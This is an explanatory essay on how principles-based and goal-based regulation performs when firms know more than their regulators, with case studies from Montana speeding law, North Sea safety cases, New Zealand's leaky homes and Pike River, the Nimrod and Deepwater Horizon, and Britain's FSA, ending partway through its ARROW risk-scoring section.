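# How principles-based regulation has performed when regulated firms outpace the regulator

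## Principles, rules and what a regulator needs to know

Principles-based regulation governs firms mainly through broadly worded requirements. The law or the regulator states the result or standard of conduct it wants, the firm works out how to comply, and the regulator judges whether the firm has done enough. Governments have used versions of it since the 1970s for oil platforms, houses, mines, banks and aircraft. Supporters value its flexibility in industries that change quickly, while critics consider it lax. Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, thought it could be either flexible or lax, depending on how a regulator applies it and on the institutions around it.

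A road authority that wants safe driving can set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, tell motorists to drive at a reasonable speed, or require a haulage company to keep a plan for driving safely and show inspectors that its drivers follow it.

The speed limit is a rule, which sets out in advance what a driver must not do. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which the driver must interpret and an official judges case by case. The duty to keep a plan is management-based regulation, under which a firm must plan for and manage its own risks and the regulator reviews its plans and practice. In some industries the firm must also produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An outcome-focused rule would fix the result, such as a ceiling on crashes per million miles, and leave everything else to the company. Some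 outcomes are measured, like the crash rate, but an outcome that has to be judged, like "adequately safe", is hard to tell apart from a principle.

| Wording | Kind of requirement | What an enforcer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not exceed 70 miles an hour" | Rule | The vehicle's speed |
| "Drive at a reasonable speed" | Principle | The speed, and what the road, traffic and vehicle allowed |
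| "No more than a set number of crashes per million miles" | Outcome-focused rule (measured) | An honest count of crashes and miles |
| "Keep a plan for driving safely" | Management-based regulation | Whether the plan is sound and whether the company follows it |

Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, found that Britain's financial regulator used the phrase for three strategies: broad standards in place of detailed rules, a focus on outcomes, and more responsibility for senior managers. Writers often treat these as one, but Black, Hopper and Band warned that each raises its own practical problems.

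They also compared what each wording can achieve, using the example of a stockbroker's duty to clients. A rule might require the broker to execute all orders of under 10,000 securities within one business day. This rule is certain and easy to apply, but a broker can avoid it by bundling small orders together, and some clients would do better with a slower sale. The principle "Treat customers fairly" fits the purpose more closely and is harder to avoid, but it is certain only if the broker and regulator agree on what fairness requires.

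### When someone has to do the working out

Montana tried the second wording in 1995, when it abolished its numerical daytime speed limit and went back to a 1955 law. That law required a speed "reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the road surface and the view ahead. In March 1996 a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at 85 miles an hour, on a dry and almost empty road, and gave him a ticket. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

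Montana's highest court decided the case, *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, in 1998. When the judges asked the Attorney General what speed would have been lawful, he said he could not give a number. About 190 officers were applying the law, each by his or her own judgement. The court struck down the speed provision as unconstitutionally vague. It reasoned that a proper answer would require calculating sight and stopping distances for the particular vehicle, which is work for highway engineers and more than a patrol officer should have to do. A dissenting judge pointed out that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years.

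The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* that by January 1999, confusion over enforcement and a slight rise in deaths had led residents to ask for more regulation. The later statute, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, combines a rule with a principle. It limits speed on ordinary highways to 70 miles an hour by day and 65 by night, and requires drivers to go slower than that when it is reasonable and prudent to do so.

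The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow had already given a general account of the difference in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), using "standard" for what this field now tends to call a principle. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas an official or a court decides afterwards what a standard required. Kaplow treated the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be short or very long. The timing determines who has to supply the expertise. For a posted speed limit, an engineer does one calculation that serves every driver on that bend. If the law instead requires a "reasonable speed", each driver must estimate it, and then the officer and the jury must do so again.

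A regulator that adopts principles because it knows too little to write rules will therefore still need expertise when it enforces them. The delay can help, because by then the regulator knows what the firm did and has to judge only the cases that arise. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with principles for the most capable AI systems, partly on the assumption that regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

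Montana's difficulty also arose partly because criminal law requires that an ordinary motorist have fair warning of what is illegal. A bank, by contrast, can ask its regulator what a principle means. Many regulators practise supervision, which is continuing oversight of a particular firm, with rights to its internal information and discretion over what to examine. This lets the two sides settle what a principle means before anyone breaks it.

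### Choosing between kinds of requirement

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted requirements by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. Technology requirements, like speed limits, apply while the firm is acting, and they prescribe equipment or steps. Performance requirements apply to the results, such as emissions or injuries. Management requirements apply to planning, at the start.

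They argue that the choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time. Performance requirements are workable when measurement is cheap. Technology requirements are workable when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because the government can find one good method and impose it. When the harm is hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, neither option is attractive, and the case for management-based regulation is strongest.

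American law required meat inspectors to look at and smell every carcass, which does little to detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry processor to find the points in its own process where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each point, monitor those points and keep records.

None of this guarantees good planning. A firm weighs the cost of planning against the expected gain, and Coglianese and Lazer gave an example in which the threat of enforcement makes matters worse. Suppose planning has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan without being told to if planning costs less than that. Now add a one-in-ten chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then force the firm to carry out at a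 cost of $2 million. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and a firm that has a choice will not look for either kind of change.

The remedy is to enforce planning and implementation together. This is the regulator's hardest job and, in their view, probably the one it faces most often. The regulator needs access to the firm's data, the technical capacity to tell whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the firm carries out the plan. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the new plans.

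Another danger of vague criteria is that some inspectors may drift into regulatory capture, serving the firms they oversee instead of the public, and read every ambiguity in the firm's favour.

Results are better where the firm's interest and the public's overlap. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported implementing at least some of the planned projects, though the figure is self-reported and "some" could mean only a few. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

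### Principles on paper and in practice

The wording of a requirement is a poor guide to how a regulator behaves, and Black's four forms of principles-based regulation separate the two. In the formal version, the rulebook contains principles. In the substantive version, the regulator interprets requirements by their purpose, discusses their meaning with firms, negotiates before it punishes, and concentrates on outcomes and firms' internal controls. Full principles-based regulation combines both. In the polycentric form, outsiders such as trade associations and consultants also help to settle what the principles mean.

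A regulator can take a principles-based approach without a principles-based law. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 but never brought it into force, so the province's securities commission changed how it enforced the old rules. Regulators can also call their approach principles-based when their written rules are not distinctive. After the energy company Enron collapsed, British accounting regulators escaped some of the political damage by describing their approach this way, although the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical.

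Black went on to describe seven paradoxes. The one about enforcement matters most where the regulator is the weaker party. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but if every breach brings a penalty, firms will demand precise instructions to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into detailed rules. A regulator can also enforce too little. One without political support tends to avoid disputes, and principles cause more of them because they depend on the firm accepting the regulator's interpretation. An inspector can more easily tell a firm how big a fire door has to be than argue about what "a safe system of work" requires.

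Detailed rules don't necessarily make a timid regulator stricter. Critics of Canada's securities regulators complained of lax enforcement under detailed rules as well. Australia's financial regulator toughened its supervision after the insurer HIH failed, without any change in the law.

The trust paradox is that principles can build trust between regulator and firm, but work only if considerable trust already exists. Firms must aim beyond the minimum, and regulators must apply the principles predictably. Black considered this paradox the key to the others and the hardest to resolve. It is even harder to resolve when the regulator cannot check what the firm tells it, because the regulator must then rely on trust instead of verification.

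### How firms outpace regulators

A firm can be ahead of its regulator in knowledge, speed or resources. A lead in knowledge produces what this field calls an expertise gap, the difference between what a firm knows about its product and what the regulator can find out and assess. Coglianese and Lazer assumed that such a gap is normal, and added that firms have no motive of their own to reveal what they know.

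Speed is a separate problem from expertise, because a regulator may understand last year's product well while the firm is selling this year's. Black and colleagues described every rule as a best guess about the future, and such guesses go out of date sooner in an industry that changes its methods often. Principles help with speed because a standard such as "reasonable" does not need rewriting when the technology changes. They do not narrow the expertise gap, and they make it matter more, since someone still has to decide what is reasonable for the new product.

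A large company can put more engineers and lawyers on a question than the agency can. The agency can respond by delegating checks to the firm's employees or a private body. Delegation saves public money and uses the firm's knowledge, but the agency may lose the practice it needs to judge the results. More staff will not necessarily help either, as the meat inspectors showed.

All of these are shortages of ability. A regulator can also have the facts, the skill and the legal power, and still do nothing. After the global financial crisis, *The Making of Good Supervision* (Viñals and Fiechter, 2010), an IMF staff note, distinguished the ability to supervise from the will to do so. *Judgment Day*, a later work on financial supervision, broke ability down into legal authority, resources, a clear strategy and good relations with other regulators. Will depends more on politics. Viñals and Fiechter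 asked society to support supervisors who say no in times of exuberance, when saying no is least popular. In its summary of the note, the IMF also warned that oversight becomes harder as the financial rulebook grows more complex, so adding rules may strain ability without affecting will. The distinction was still needed after the bank failures of 2023, when Adrian, Melo and colleagues (2023) wrote *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act*.

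### See, judge, act

To enforce a principle, a regulator must obtain the facts, assess them, and intervene. A failure at any of these steps lets the breach go unpunished. The Montana officer obtained the facts by clocking the car, and he intervened, but neither he nor the state could say what the standard required.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A firm skips a safety test that a principle arguably requires. The chance that the regulator learns of it is 0.5. If it learns of it, the chance that it correctly recognises a breach is 0.5. If it recognises a breach, the chance that it imposes a penalty is 0.4. The chance of punishment is then

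0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

or one in ten. A fine of $10 million has an expected cost to the firm of $1 million, and if the test would have cost $3 million, skipping it pays. To remove the profit by fines alone, the legislature would have to set the fine at $30 million.

Because the chances multiply, a high one cannot make up for a very low one. Perfect information would double the expected cost to $2 million, which is still less than the price of the test. If political pressure instead cut the chance of a penalty from 0.4 to 0.1, and the other two chances stayed at 0.5, the expected cost would drop to $250,000. Even if inspectors then found and recognised every breach, it would rise only to $1 million. The three chances are also less independent than the calculation implies. An agency that does not want a confrontation may decide not to look for breaches, and its unwillingness to act is then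 mistaken for a lack of information.

The calculation omits other reasons to run the test. Victims can sue. Customers may leave a company known for making people ill, though Coglianese and Lazer noted that investigators often struggle to trace contamination to a particular plant. The regulator may have better tools than a fine, such as an order to stop. Many managers would also run the test because they think it right.

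That last restraint may be weaker than it looks. Black's ethical paradox is that principles invite firms to think about what is right but also make them carry the risk of guessing wrong, and firms manage risks by weighing them. Consultants were advising financial firms to treat compliance this way. Once firms treat compliance as risk management, she argued, non-compliance becomes an option, and they start to ask whether they are likely to get away with it.

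### Which cases come to light

Most of what we know about regulators failing to see, judge or act comes from disasters. An explosion or a bank collapse brings an inquiry with the power to open files and question officials. There is seldom an inquiry when a cautious firm and an alert regulator avoid trouble, and none when a bad regulator is lucky. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it did at the time. Political reaction adds to the distortion because, as Black observed, support swings away from principles and towards detailed prescription in a crisis.

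Suppose that 100 industries work under principles and 100 under detailed rules, that five of each suffer a disaster, and that an inquiry into each disaster finds that the regulator missed something. A reader who studied only the five disasters under principles would conclude that principles had failed, even though the disaster rate was the same under detailed rules. The reader also couldn't tell how many regulators of the other 190 industries had missed just as much.

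## Safety goals for oil platforms, homes and mines, 1972 to 2012

Britain's general move from safety rules to safety goals began as a response to ordinary workplace accidents, which around 1970 were killing about 1,000 people a year and injuring half a million. The government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law, and the committee reported in July 1972. Ashton (2022) recounts in *Why Robens?* that the committee found nine main groups of statutes, nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and seven inspectorates spread over five government departments. Under two of the main Acts, a new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

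The committee's best evidence against detailed rules was that only one in six accidents reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. Even perfect enforcement would not have prevented most of the reported accidents. The rules may still have been useful, since nobody can count the accidents they did prevent. Robens put much of the blame on "apathy". He thought people had come to see safety as a matter of external rules and inspectors, so managers and workers took too little responsibility for it.

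Trade unions wanted more factory inspectors and higher fines. According to the historian Chris Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, the committee quickly dismissed that view and was more sympathetic to the employers' proposals. Its chairman, Robens, was already controversial. He had led the Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people.

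The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. It requires every employer to protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer accused of breaking this duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so the prosecutor does not need to know the business as well as the employer does. The Act also created a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

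### Piper Alpha

The 1974 Act began to apply in the North Sea in 1977, but the Department of Energy enforced it there, alongside older and more detailed offshore regulations. The department also oversaw oil production, which some people considered a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Its inspectors visited Occidental's Piper Alpha platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. On 6 July 1988 the platform exploded and burned, killing 167 people and leaving 61 survivors.

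Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, spent 13 months on the inquiry, and Vielvoye (1990) summarised his findings. The night shift had tried to restart a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve, and the cover fitted in the valve's place leaked. Occidental had a permit system to prevent this, but both the system and the handover between shifts had broken down. The diesel fire pumps were on manual control. Even if the pipes had held water, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads, a fault the company had long known about.

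Cullen thought the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. The energy secretary told Parliament that inspectors had found deficiencies on Piper Alpha, and that some had led to successful prosecutions of Occidental (Hansard, 1990). But the inspectors checked a sample of the equipment and did not examine how the company managed safety, and checking equipment may not reveal faults in a permit system. The department was also short of staff, but Cullen doubted that more inspections of the same kind would have been enough.

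He also criticised the regulations themselves, because they imposed solutions, lagged behind the technology and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of safety. He recommended that the main regulations set objectives, but wanted detailed requirements to remain in some areas.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. On 1 April 1991 it moved the offshore inspectors to HSE, where they were to form the core of a "considerably strengthened" division (Hansard, 1991). Cullen had asked for a specialist inspectorate whose chief answered directly to the head of HSE. He had also asked the regulator to keep a database of leaks and look for trends, so that it would know things about the industry that no single company knew.

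### How an offshore safety case works

Regulations that took effect in 1993 required the company running an installation to write a safety case for it and send this to HSE. From 30 November 1995, operating without an accepted safety case was illegal.

The company starts by listing the hazards, and then estimates how likely each one is and how many people it would kill. The following figures are invented. Suppose a platform has a serious gas leak once in ten years, one leak in 50 ignites, one fire in ten reaches the living quarters before people can leave, and such a fire kills 40. The expected number of deaths a year is

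0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.008

Next the company looks for measures that would lower the figure. A fire wall that halves the chance of the fire reaching the living quarters prevents 0.004 deaths a year, or 0.1 over the platform's remaining 25 years. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the wall is worth £200,000.

The company must then show that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English courts have taken "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A wall costing £400,000, twice its benefit, would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably have to build it because that ratio is hard to call gross. If the wall cost £10 million, or fifty times its benefit, the company could refuse. The law does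 not fix the ratio between two and fifty at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

The answer also depends on the company's estimates. If the company assumed that one leak in 500 ignites, the wall would be worth only £20,000, and the company could fairly argue against spending £400,000 on it. The regulator can enforce the test only if it can challenge the ignition figure. In 1995, HSE's list of unresolved problems included whether the models and data behind such estimates were adequate.

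Besides the numbers, the safety case describes how the company manages safety day to day, including how it audits itself. The company also has to provide a temporary refuge where the crew can shelter while they prepare to leave.

HSE's specialists then read the case and raise objections. They usually discuss a concern informally before sending a written "issue note", which is graded by severity. If an issue has the most serious grade, HSE will not accept the case until the company has resolved it. Once HSE accepts the case, it becomes the basis of an inspection plan for that installation. Inspectors check, for example, whether the company has made the improvements it promised and whether offshore managers have had emergency training. They therefore test the company's own account of how it controls its risks, which the Department of Energy's inspectors had not done.

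### What the safety cases changed

By March 1995, HSE had sent companies 588 issue notes in the two most serious grades. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) lists some of the results. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

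Most notes had smaller effects. In a sample, about 10% led to tangible safety improvements, 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and 45% led it to send more information. Sceptics in the industry complained of too much paperwork. HSE replied that companies did more thorough work because they knew someone would probe it. That is plausible, and one manager said the regulations had forced his company back to first principles. But HSE conceded that the effect was hard to measure.

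The evaluation also estimated the change in risk, using 13 safety cases that had enough data. On one steel platform from 1978, each worker's yearly chance of death was due to fall from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000. With about 310 people working there in rotation, expected deaths would drop from 1.2 a year to 0.26. Eight of the 13 installations started at or above one in 1,000, which HSE generally treated as the highest risk any worker should face. After the planned work, only one would still be at or above that level, a small platform that usually had nobody on it. Across all 13, expected deaths would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70%.

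These were predictions from the companies' own calculations. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. HSE also warned that other laws, commercial changes and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, and nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Most of the others credited Cullen's report.

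The new regime cost the industry roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. It also put pressure on the regulator, HSE, which had to decide on every existing installation by the deadline and used the number of acceptances as a main measure of progress. With eight months left, HSE had finished assessing 92 cases, against a planned 118. An agency in that position has a reason to accept a case it might otherwise have questioned for longer.

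Later data are mixed. British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But when HSE inspected maintenance on nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found that standards varied widely between companies and that some senior managers knew too little about the state of their safety equipment. HSE counted 85 major or significant leaks of oil and gas in 2009–10, up from 61 the year before. Leaks are a more useful measure than disasters because they happen often enough to show a trend, and each serious one could have become a fire.

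### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand adopted goals for its buildings, but with far weaker checks. The Building Act 1991 and the code that followed let builders depart from the standard methods if they could show that an "alternative solution" met the code's requirements. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government hoped to encourage innovation and lower costs. The government also let private certifiers compete with local councils to check plans and inspect buildings.

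The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, and the structural frame to last at least 50 years. The 50-year requirement was numerical, but nobody could measure whether a new house would meet it. The council or certifier only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building complied, and the law did not require any inspections.

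From the mid-1990s, a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand, with flat plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders often fixed the cladding directly to the timber frame, without a gap for water to drain through, and from 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives the rain into joints. Water got trapped behind the cladding, and some frames rotted within two years.

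In 2002 the Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, asked the former State Services Commissioner Don Hunn to lead an inquiry. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) concluded that the whole industry had failed and that the checkers were not the fundamental cause. Developers had cut costs, and large sites could have more than 50 subcontractors with nobody in overall charge. Companies that built standard houses to well-tried designs had generally avoided the problem.

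The checkers still had reasons to be lenient. There was little evidence of inspections before the cladding went on, when an inspector could still have seen whether the waterproofing around the windows was in place. People in the industry explained that fees at the market rate would not pay for such an inspection. Some councils judged their staff by how quickly they issued consents. Hunn and colleagues found little difference between how councils and private certifiers performed, so competition alone does not explain the failure. Both relied on product appraisals, many of which were based largely on the manufacturers' claims, according to extracts from the inquiry's work that Laxon published.

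The inquiry also contains a rare comparison of two wordings within one code, applied by the same inspectors. The section on structural strength came with highly prescriptive methods and detailed criteria for judging alternatives, which the sections on moisture and durability lacked. Hunn and colleagues heard that inspectors found those two sections so vague that they avoided them and put their effort into checking structure. This is testimony rather than measurement, but it is good evidence that the vague wording itself did harm, both by making the requirements harder to enforce and by leading inspectors to give them less attention.

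Vancouver's experience is evidence against blaming leaky homes too heavily on goal-based building codes. More than half of about 800 apartment complexes built there between 1980 and 1995 leaked, but Canada's national model code did not switch to stated objectives until 2005. Similar cladding failed in North Carolina, where in 1996 the state's building code council effectively banned systems without drainage.

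New Zealand's regulator reacted later, and the Authority's chairman apologised in 2002 for not having told the minister about leaking buildings until that April, as Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records. The minister accepted that any earlier information would have been anecdotal. The Authority was short of staff, and Hunn's group thought it also lacked the legal power to do its job. The reform's designers had proposed a waterproofing standard to protect building materials and a compulsory guarantee for new houses, but Parliament had left out both. The guarantee would have given buyers someone to claim against when developers closed down their companies, as many did.

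The estimated cost grew quickly. Hunn and colleagues guessed NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million for apartments built over a decade. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost for all affected homes at NZ$11.3 billion, based on a consensus figure of 42,000 homes within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives estimates of up to NZ$33 billion.

Layton argued that none of these figures is the net cost of the 1991 reform, because some homes would have leaked under the old law too and the new one allowed cheaper building methods. Converting the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices cuts it to NZ$5.6 billion, even before discounting for the years between the reform and the repairs. He even thought the reform could conceivably have had a net benefit. That seems generous, but he is right that repair costs alone can't show whether the reform was worthwhile.

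A new Act in 2004 kept the goals and tightened the checking. Councils had to prove their competence to an accreditation body, and private certifiers could return only if they had arrangements to protect consumers. None had returned when Layton wrote. Leaks have continued, and BRANZ (2020), New Zealand's building research organisation, reported them in houses less than ten years old. The Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017, which spread through cladding, also happened under a British code that set goals.

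### Pike River

New Zealand made the same change in workplace safety in 1992, when a general duty to take "all practicable steps" replaced much of its special mining law. An explosion in the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men on 19 November 2010. *Commission's Report* (Pike River Royal Commission, 2012) gives the official findings.

Under the older law, a mine manager had to submit detailed plans each year, and work could not go ahead until an inspector approved them. The Department of Labour's inspectors first visited Pike River in early 2007, when the company had already settled the design and was digging the access tunnel. Quarry Magazine's *Department found wanting on Pike River* (2012) reported that by the time of the explosion the whole country had two mine inspectors, with little training or support. The department had 145 general workplace inspectors in 2009–10, or 0.8 for every 10,000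 employees, and the Pike River Royal Commission found that Australian states generally had more.

Inspectors visited the Pike River mine every three months and chose light oversight because they assumed the company followed best practice. The Pike River Royal Commission singled out the missing second exit as the plainest sign that this approach had failed. The company relied on ladders up a ventilation shaft more than 100 metres high, which miners could not have climbed in a fire. The inspectors knew about the shaft and did not force the company to build a proper exit, so more information would not have helped much with this problem.

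They knew less about methane than they could have. In the mine's last 48 days, workers filed 21 reports of the gas reaching explosive levels. Those reports stayed inside the company, where managers under pressure to produce coal did not act on them.

The commission blamed the company for starting production before the mine was ready. It also found that the department lacked the "focus, capacity or strategies" to make sure the company obeyed the law, as World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reported. A follow-up inquiry into the department in 2013 advised that a good regulator concentrates on reducing harm and not on risks to its own reputation, according to Engineering News' *Pike River report assigns no blame*.

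The commission took Queensland and New South Wales as its models. Both states combined general duties with detailed mining regulations and had stronger inspectorates. The commission did not recommend returning to the old mining law. RNZ (2012) reported that it also recommended letting unions appoint check inspectors with the power to close an unsafe mine. Such inspectors would have known about the methane without waiting for the company to tell them.

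### A safety case that missed the fire

New Zealand had no one doing the work that HSE did offshore. But a safety case and an independent adviser to look at it may not be enough either, as the loss of a British military aircraft shows. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The likely cause was fuel that overflowed from a tank and touched a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. The aircraft's design flaws dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989.

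The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, finished only the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts, a team in the ministry wrote the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that careful work would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

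Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. They used the safety case to document what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards it had identified open and more than 30% unclassified, and the ministry accepted the work without noticing. QinetiQ raised no effective objection. Cullen had intended safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk", a phrase quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

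A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it gives people a document to point to when someone raises a doubt. The safeguard is a reader who gains nothing from approving the case and knows enough to object. The ministry both operated the aircraft and judged their safety, whereas HSE owned none of the oil platforms it regulated. In 2010 the ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority.

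### Deepwater Horizon

American offshore regulation in 2010 relied much more on detailed rules, and it failed too. On 20 April that year, gas and oil escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The well leaked for 87 days.

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased out the seabed and collected royalties on the oil, so it had the same conflict of interest as Britain's Department of Energy before Piper Alpha. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in 2011, found that the inspectors had too little training for the technology they were inspecting.

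The detailed rules had gaps where the technology had advanced. Before leaving a well, a crew lowers the pressure inside it to see whether the cement keeps the oil and gas out. On the day of the explosion, the crew ran this test and misread the result. The government's rules did not require the test or explain how to interpret it.

Another rule did cover a vital piece of equipment and was clear enough, but the regulator did not apply it. It required a company applying to drill to submit information showing that the emergency shears on the seabed could cut through its drill pipe. The regulator could have enforced the rule by asking one question, but the engineer who reviewed BP's application testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this information.

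Since the early 1990s, the agency had considered requiring companies to run safety management systems, but it left them voluntary after the industry resisted. It made them compulsory within six months of the disaster.

Goal-based law would not necessarily have prevented the blowout. In August 2009, eight months earlier, the Montara well off north-western Australia had blown out after its cement failed, and it leaked for more than ten weeks. Australia's offshore law set objectives and left the methods to the company. The official inquiry found that the Northern Territory's regulator checked so little that it had almost no chance of discovering the company's poor practices. The two wells failed in similar ways under different kinds of law, and in both cases the regulator had approved plans that it had not properly examined.

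### Comparing whole regimes

The presidential commission found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway relied mainly on goals, but they also had better-staffed regulators, and their wells, workforces and accident reporting differed from those in America. The comparison supports the North Sea regimes as a whole but cannot show how much the reliance on goals contributed.

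Disasters are too rare to show whether a safety law worked. Suppose an offshore industry has one every 30 years on average, and a new law halves the risk. The chance of 30 years without a disaster rises from about 37% to 61%. A long period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the law worked, and so is Britain's record since Piper Alpha.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US National Academies study for the American pipeline regulator, argues that the usual contrast between "prescriptive" and "performance-based" regulation is too crude to be useful. It instead classifies requirements by whether they tell a firm what to do or what to achieve, and by whether they address one part of the problem or the whole of it. Under this classification, management-based regulation tells firms what to do, although its supporters usually call it performance-based.

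The committee was also sceptical of general lists of advantages and disadvantages. Whether a requirement works depends on the hazard, what the firms can do and what the regulator can check. A regulator that cannot judge its success by counting disasters has to track things it can observe more often, such as leaks, overdue maintenance and the quality of firms' own analyses. Collecting and interpreting that information requires specialists.

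## The Financial Services Authority and its principles, 1997 to 2013

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the regulator most closely identified with principles-based regulation. The government created it in 1997 to combine nine existing regulators, and it gained its full powers in December 2001. It checked that banks and insurers could pay what they owed (prudential regulation) and that firms treated customers properly (conduct regulation). Its conduct work covered some 25,000 intermediaries as well as the big banks.

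The FSA's rulebook opened with eleven Principles for Businesses. One required a firm to "conduct its business with integrity" and another to "maintain adequate financial resources". A firm also had to pay due regard to its customers' interests "and treat them fairly", and to deal with its regulators "in an open and cooperative way". The FSA could fine a firm for breaching a principle even if the firm had broken no detailed rule.

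In August 2004, Citigroup's traders in London sold more than €11 billion of European government bonds within seconds, which pushed prices down, and then bought some back more cheaply. The FSA made the bank pay nearly £14 million for breaching two of its principles, one on care and one on management control.

The FSA had several thousand pages of ordinary rules in addition to its principles, according to *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010). It couldn't have removed all of these rules, because European Union law required many of them.

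### The regulatory dividend

In 2006 the FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, complained of "an unhappy alliance of high level principles and detailed rules and guidance". In the programme that followed in April 2007, the FSA promised to cut back the detailed rules, focus on outcomes, and let senior managers decide how to achieve them.

The FSA also offered firms a reward, which it described in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report on its own part in that bank's collapse. Firms that were well run and open with the regulator could earn a "regulatory dividend", which might mean less frequent reviews, fewer demands for improvement, more reliance on the firm's own managers, or even a lower capital requirement. The FSA later called the idea flawed because it rewarded firms for behaviour that should have been the minimum.

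Ministers wanted a regulator that did not drive business away. Finance was a large source of jobs and tax revenue, and banks could move trading from London to New York or Frankfurt. The law that gave the FSA its powers required it to consider Britain's competitiveness. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "Not just a light touch but a limited touch". That same month the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision was getting in the way of innovation. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. American regulators used several times as many for banks of that size. McCarthy showed the letter to the FSA's board, which did not object.

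The FSA concluded in 2011 that if it had proposed tougher supervision before the summer of 2007, it would almost certainly have faced complaints that it was harming London. The speeches and the letter support this conclusion, although the FSA had an interest in reaching it because it was explaining its own failure.

### How ARROW rated a firm

The FSA could not examine every firm closely, so it used a scoring system called ARROW to decide where to send its supervisors. Supervisors rated the harm a firm could do, mostly from figures in its regular returns. They estimated the probability that something would go wrong by looking at the risks in the firm's business and then at how well its managers and controls dealt with them. The product of harm and probability determined how much attention the firm received.

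The following figures are invented, and ARROW itself used bands such as "medium high". Suppose a bank's failure would cost the public £100 billion and supervisors think it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. The expected harm is £100 million. A broker whose failure would cost £2 billion, with a 1 in 10 chance, has an expected harm of £200 million and would get more attention. But if the bank's true chance of failing is 1 in 50, its expected harm is £2 billion, ten times the broker's, and the supervisors are concentrating on the wrong firm.

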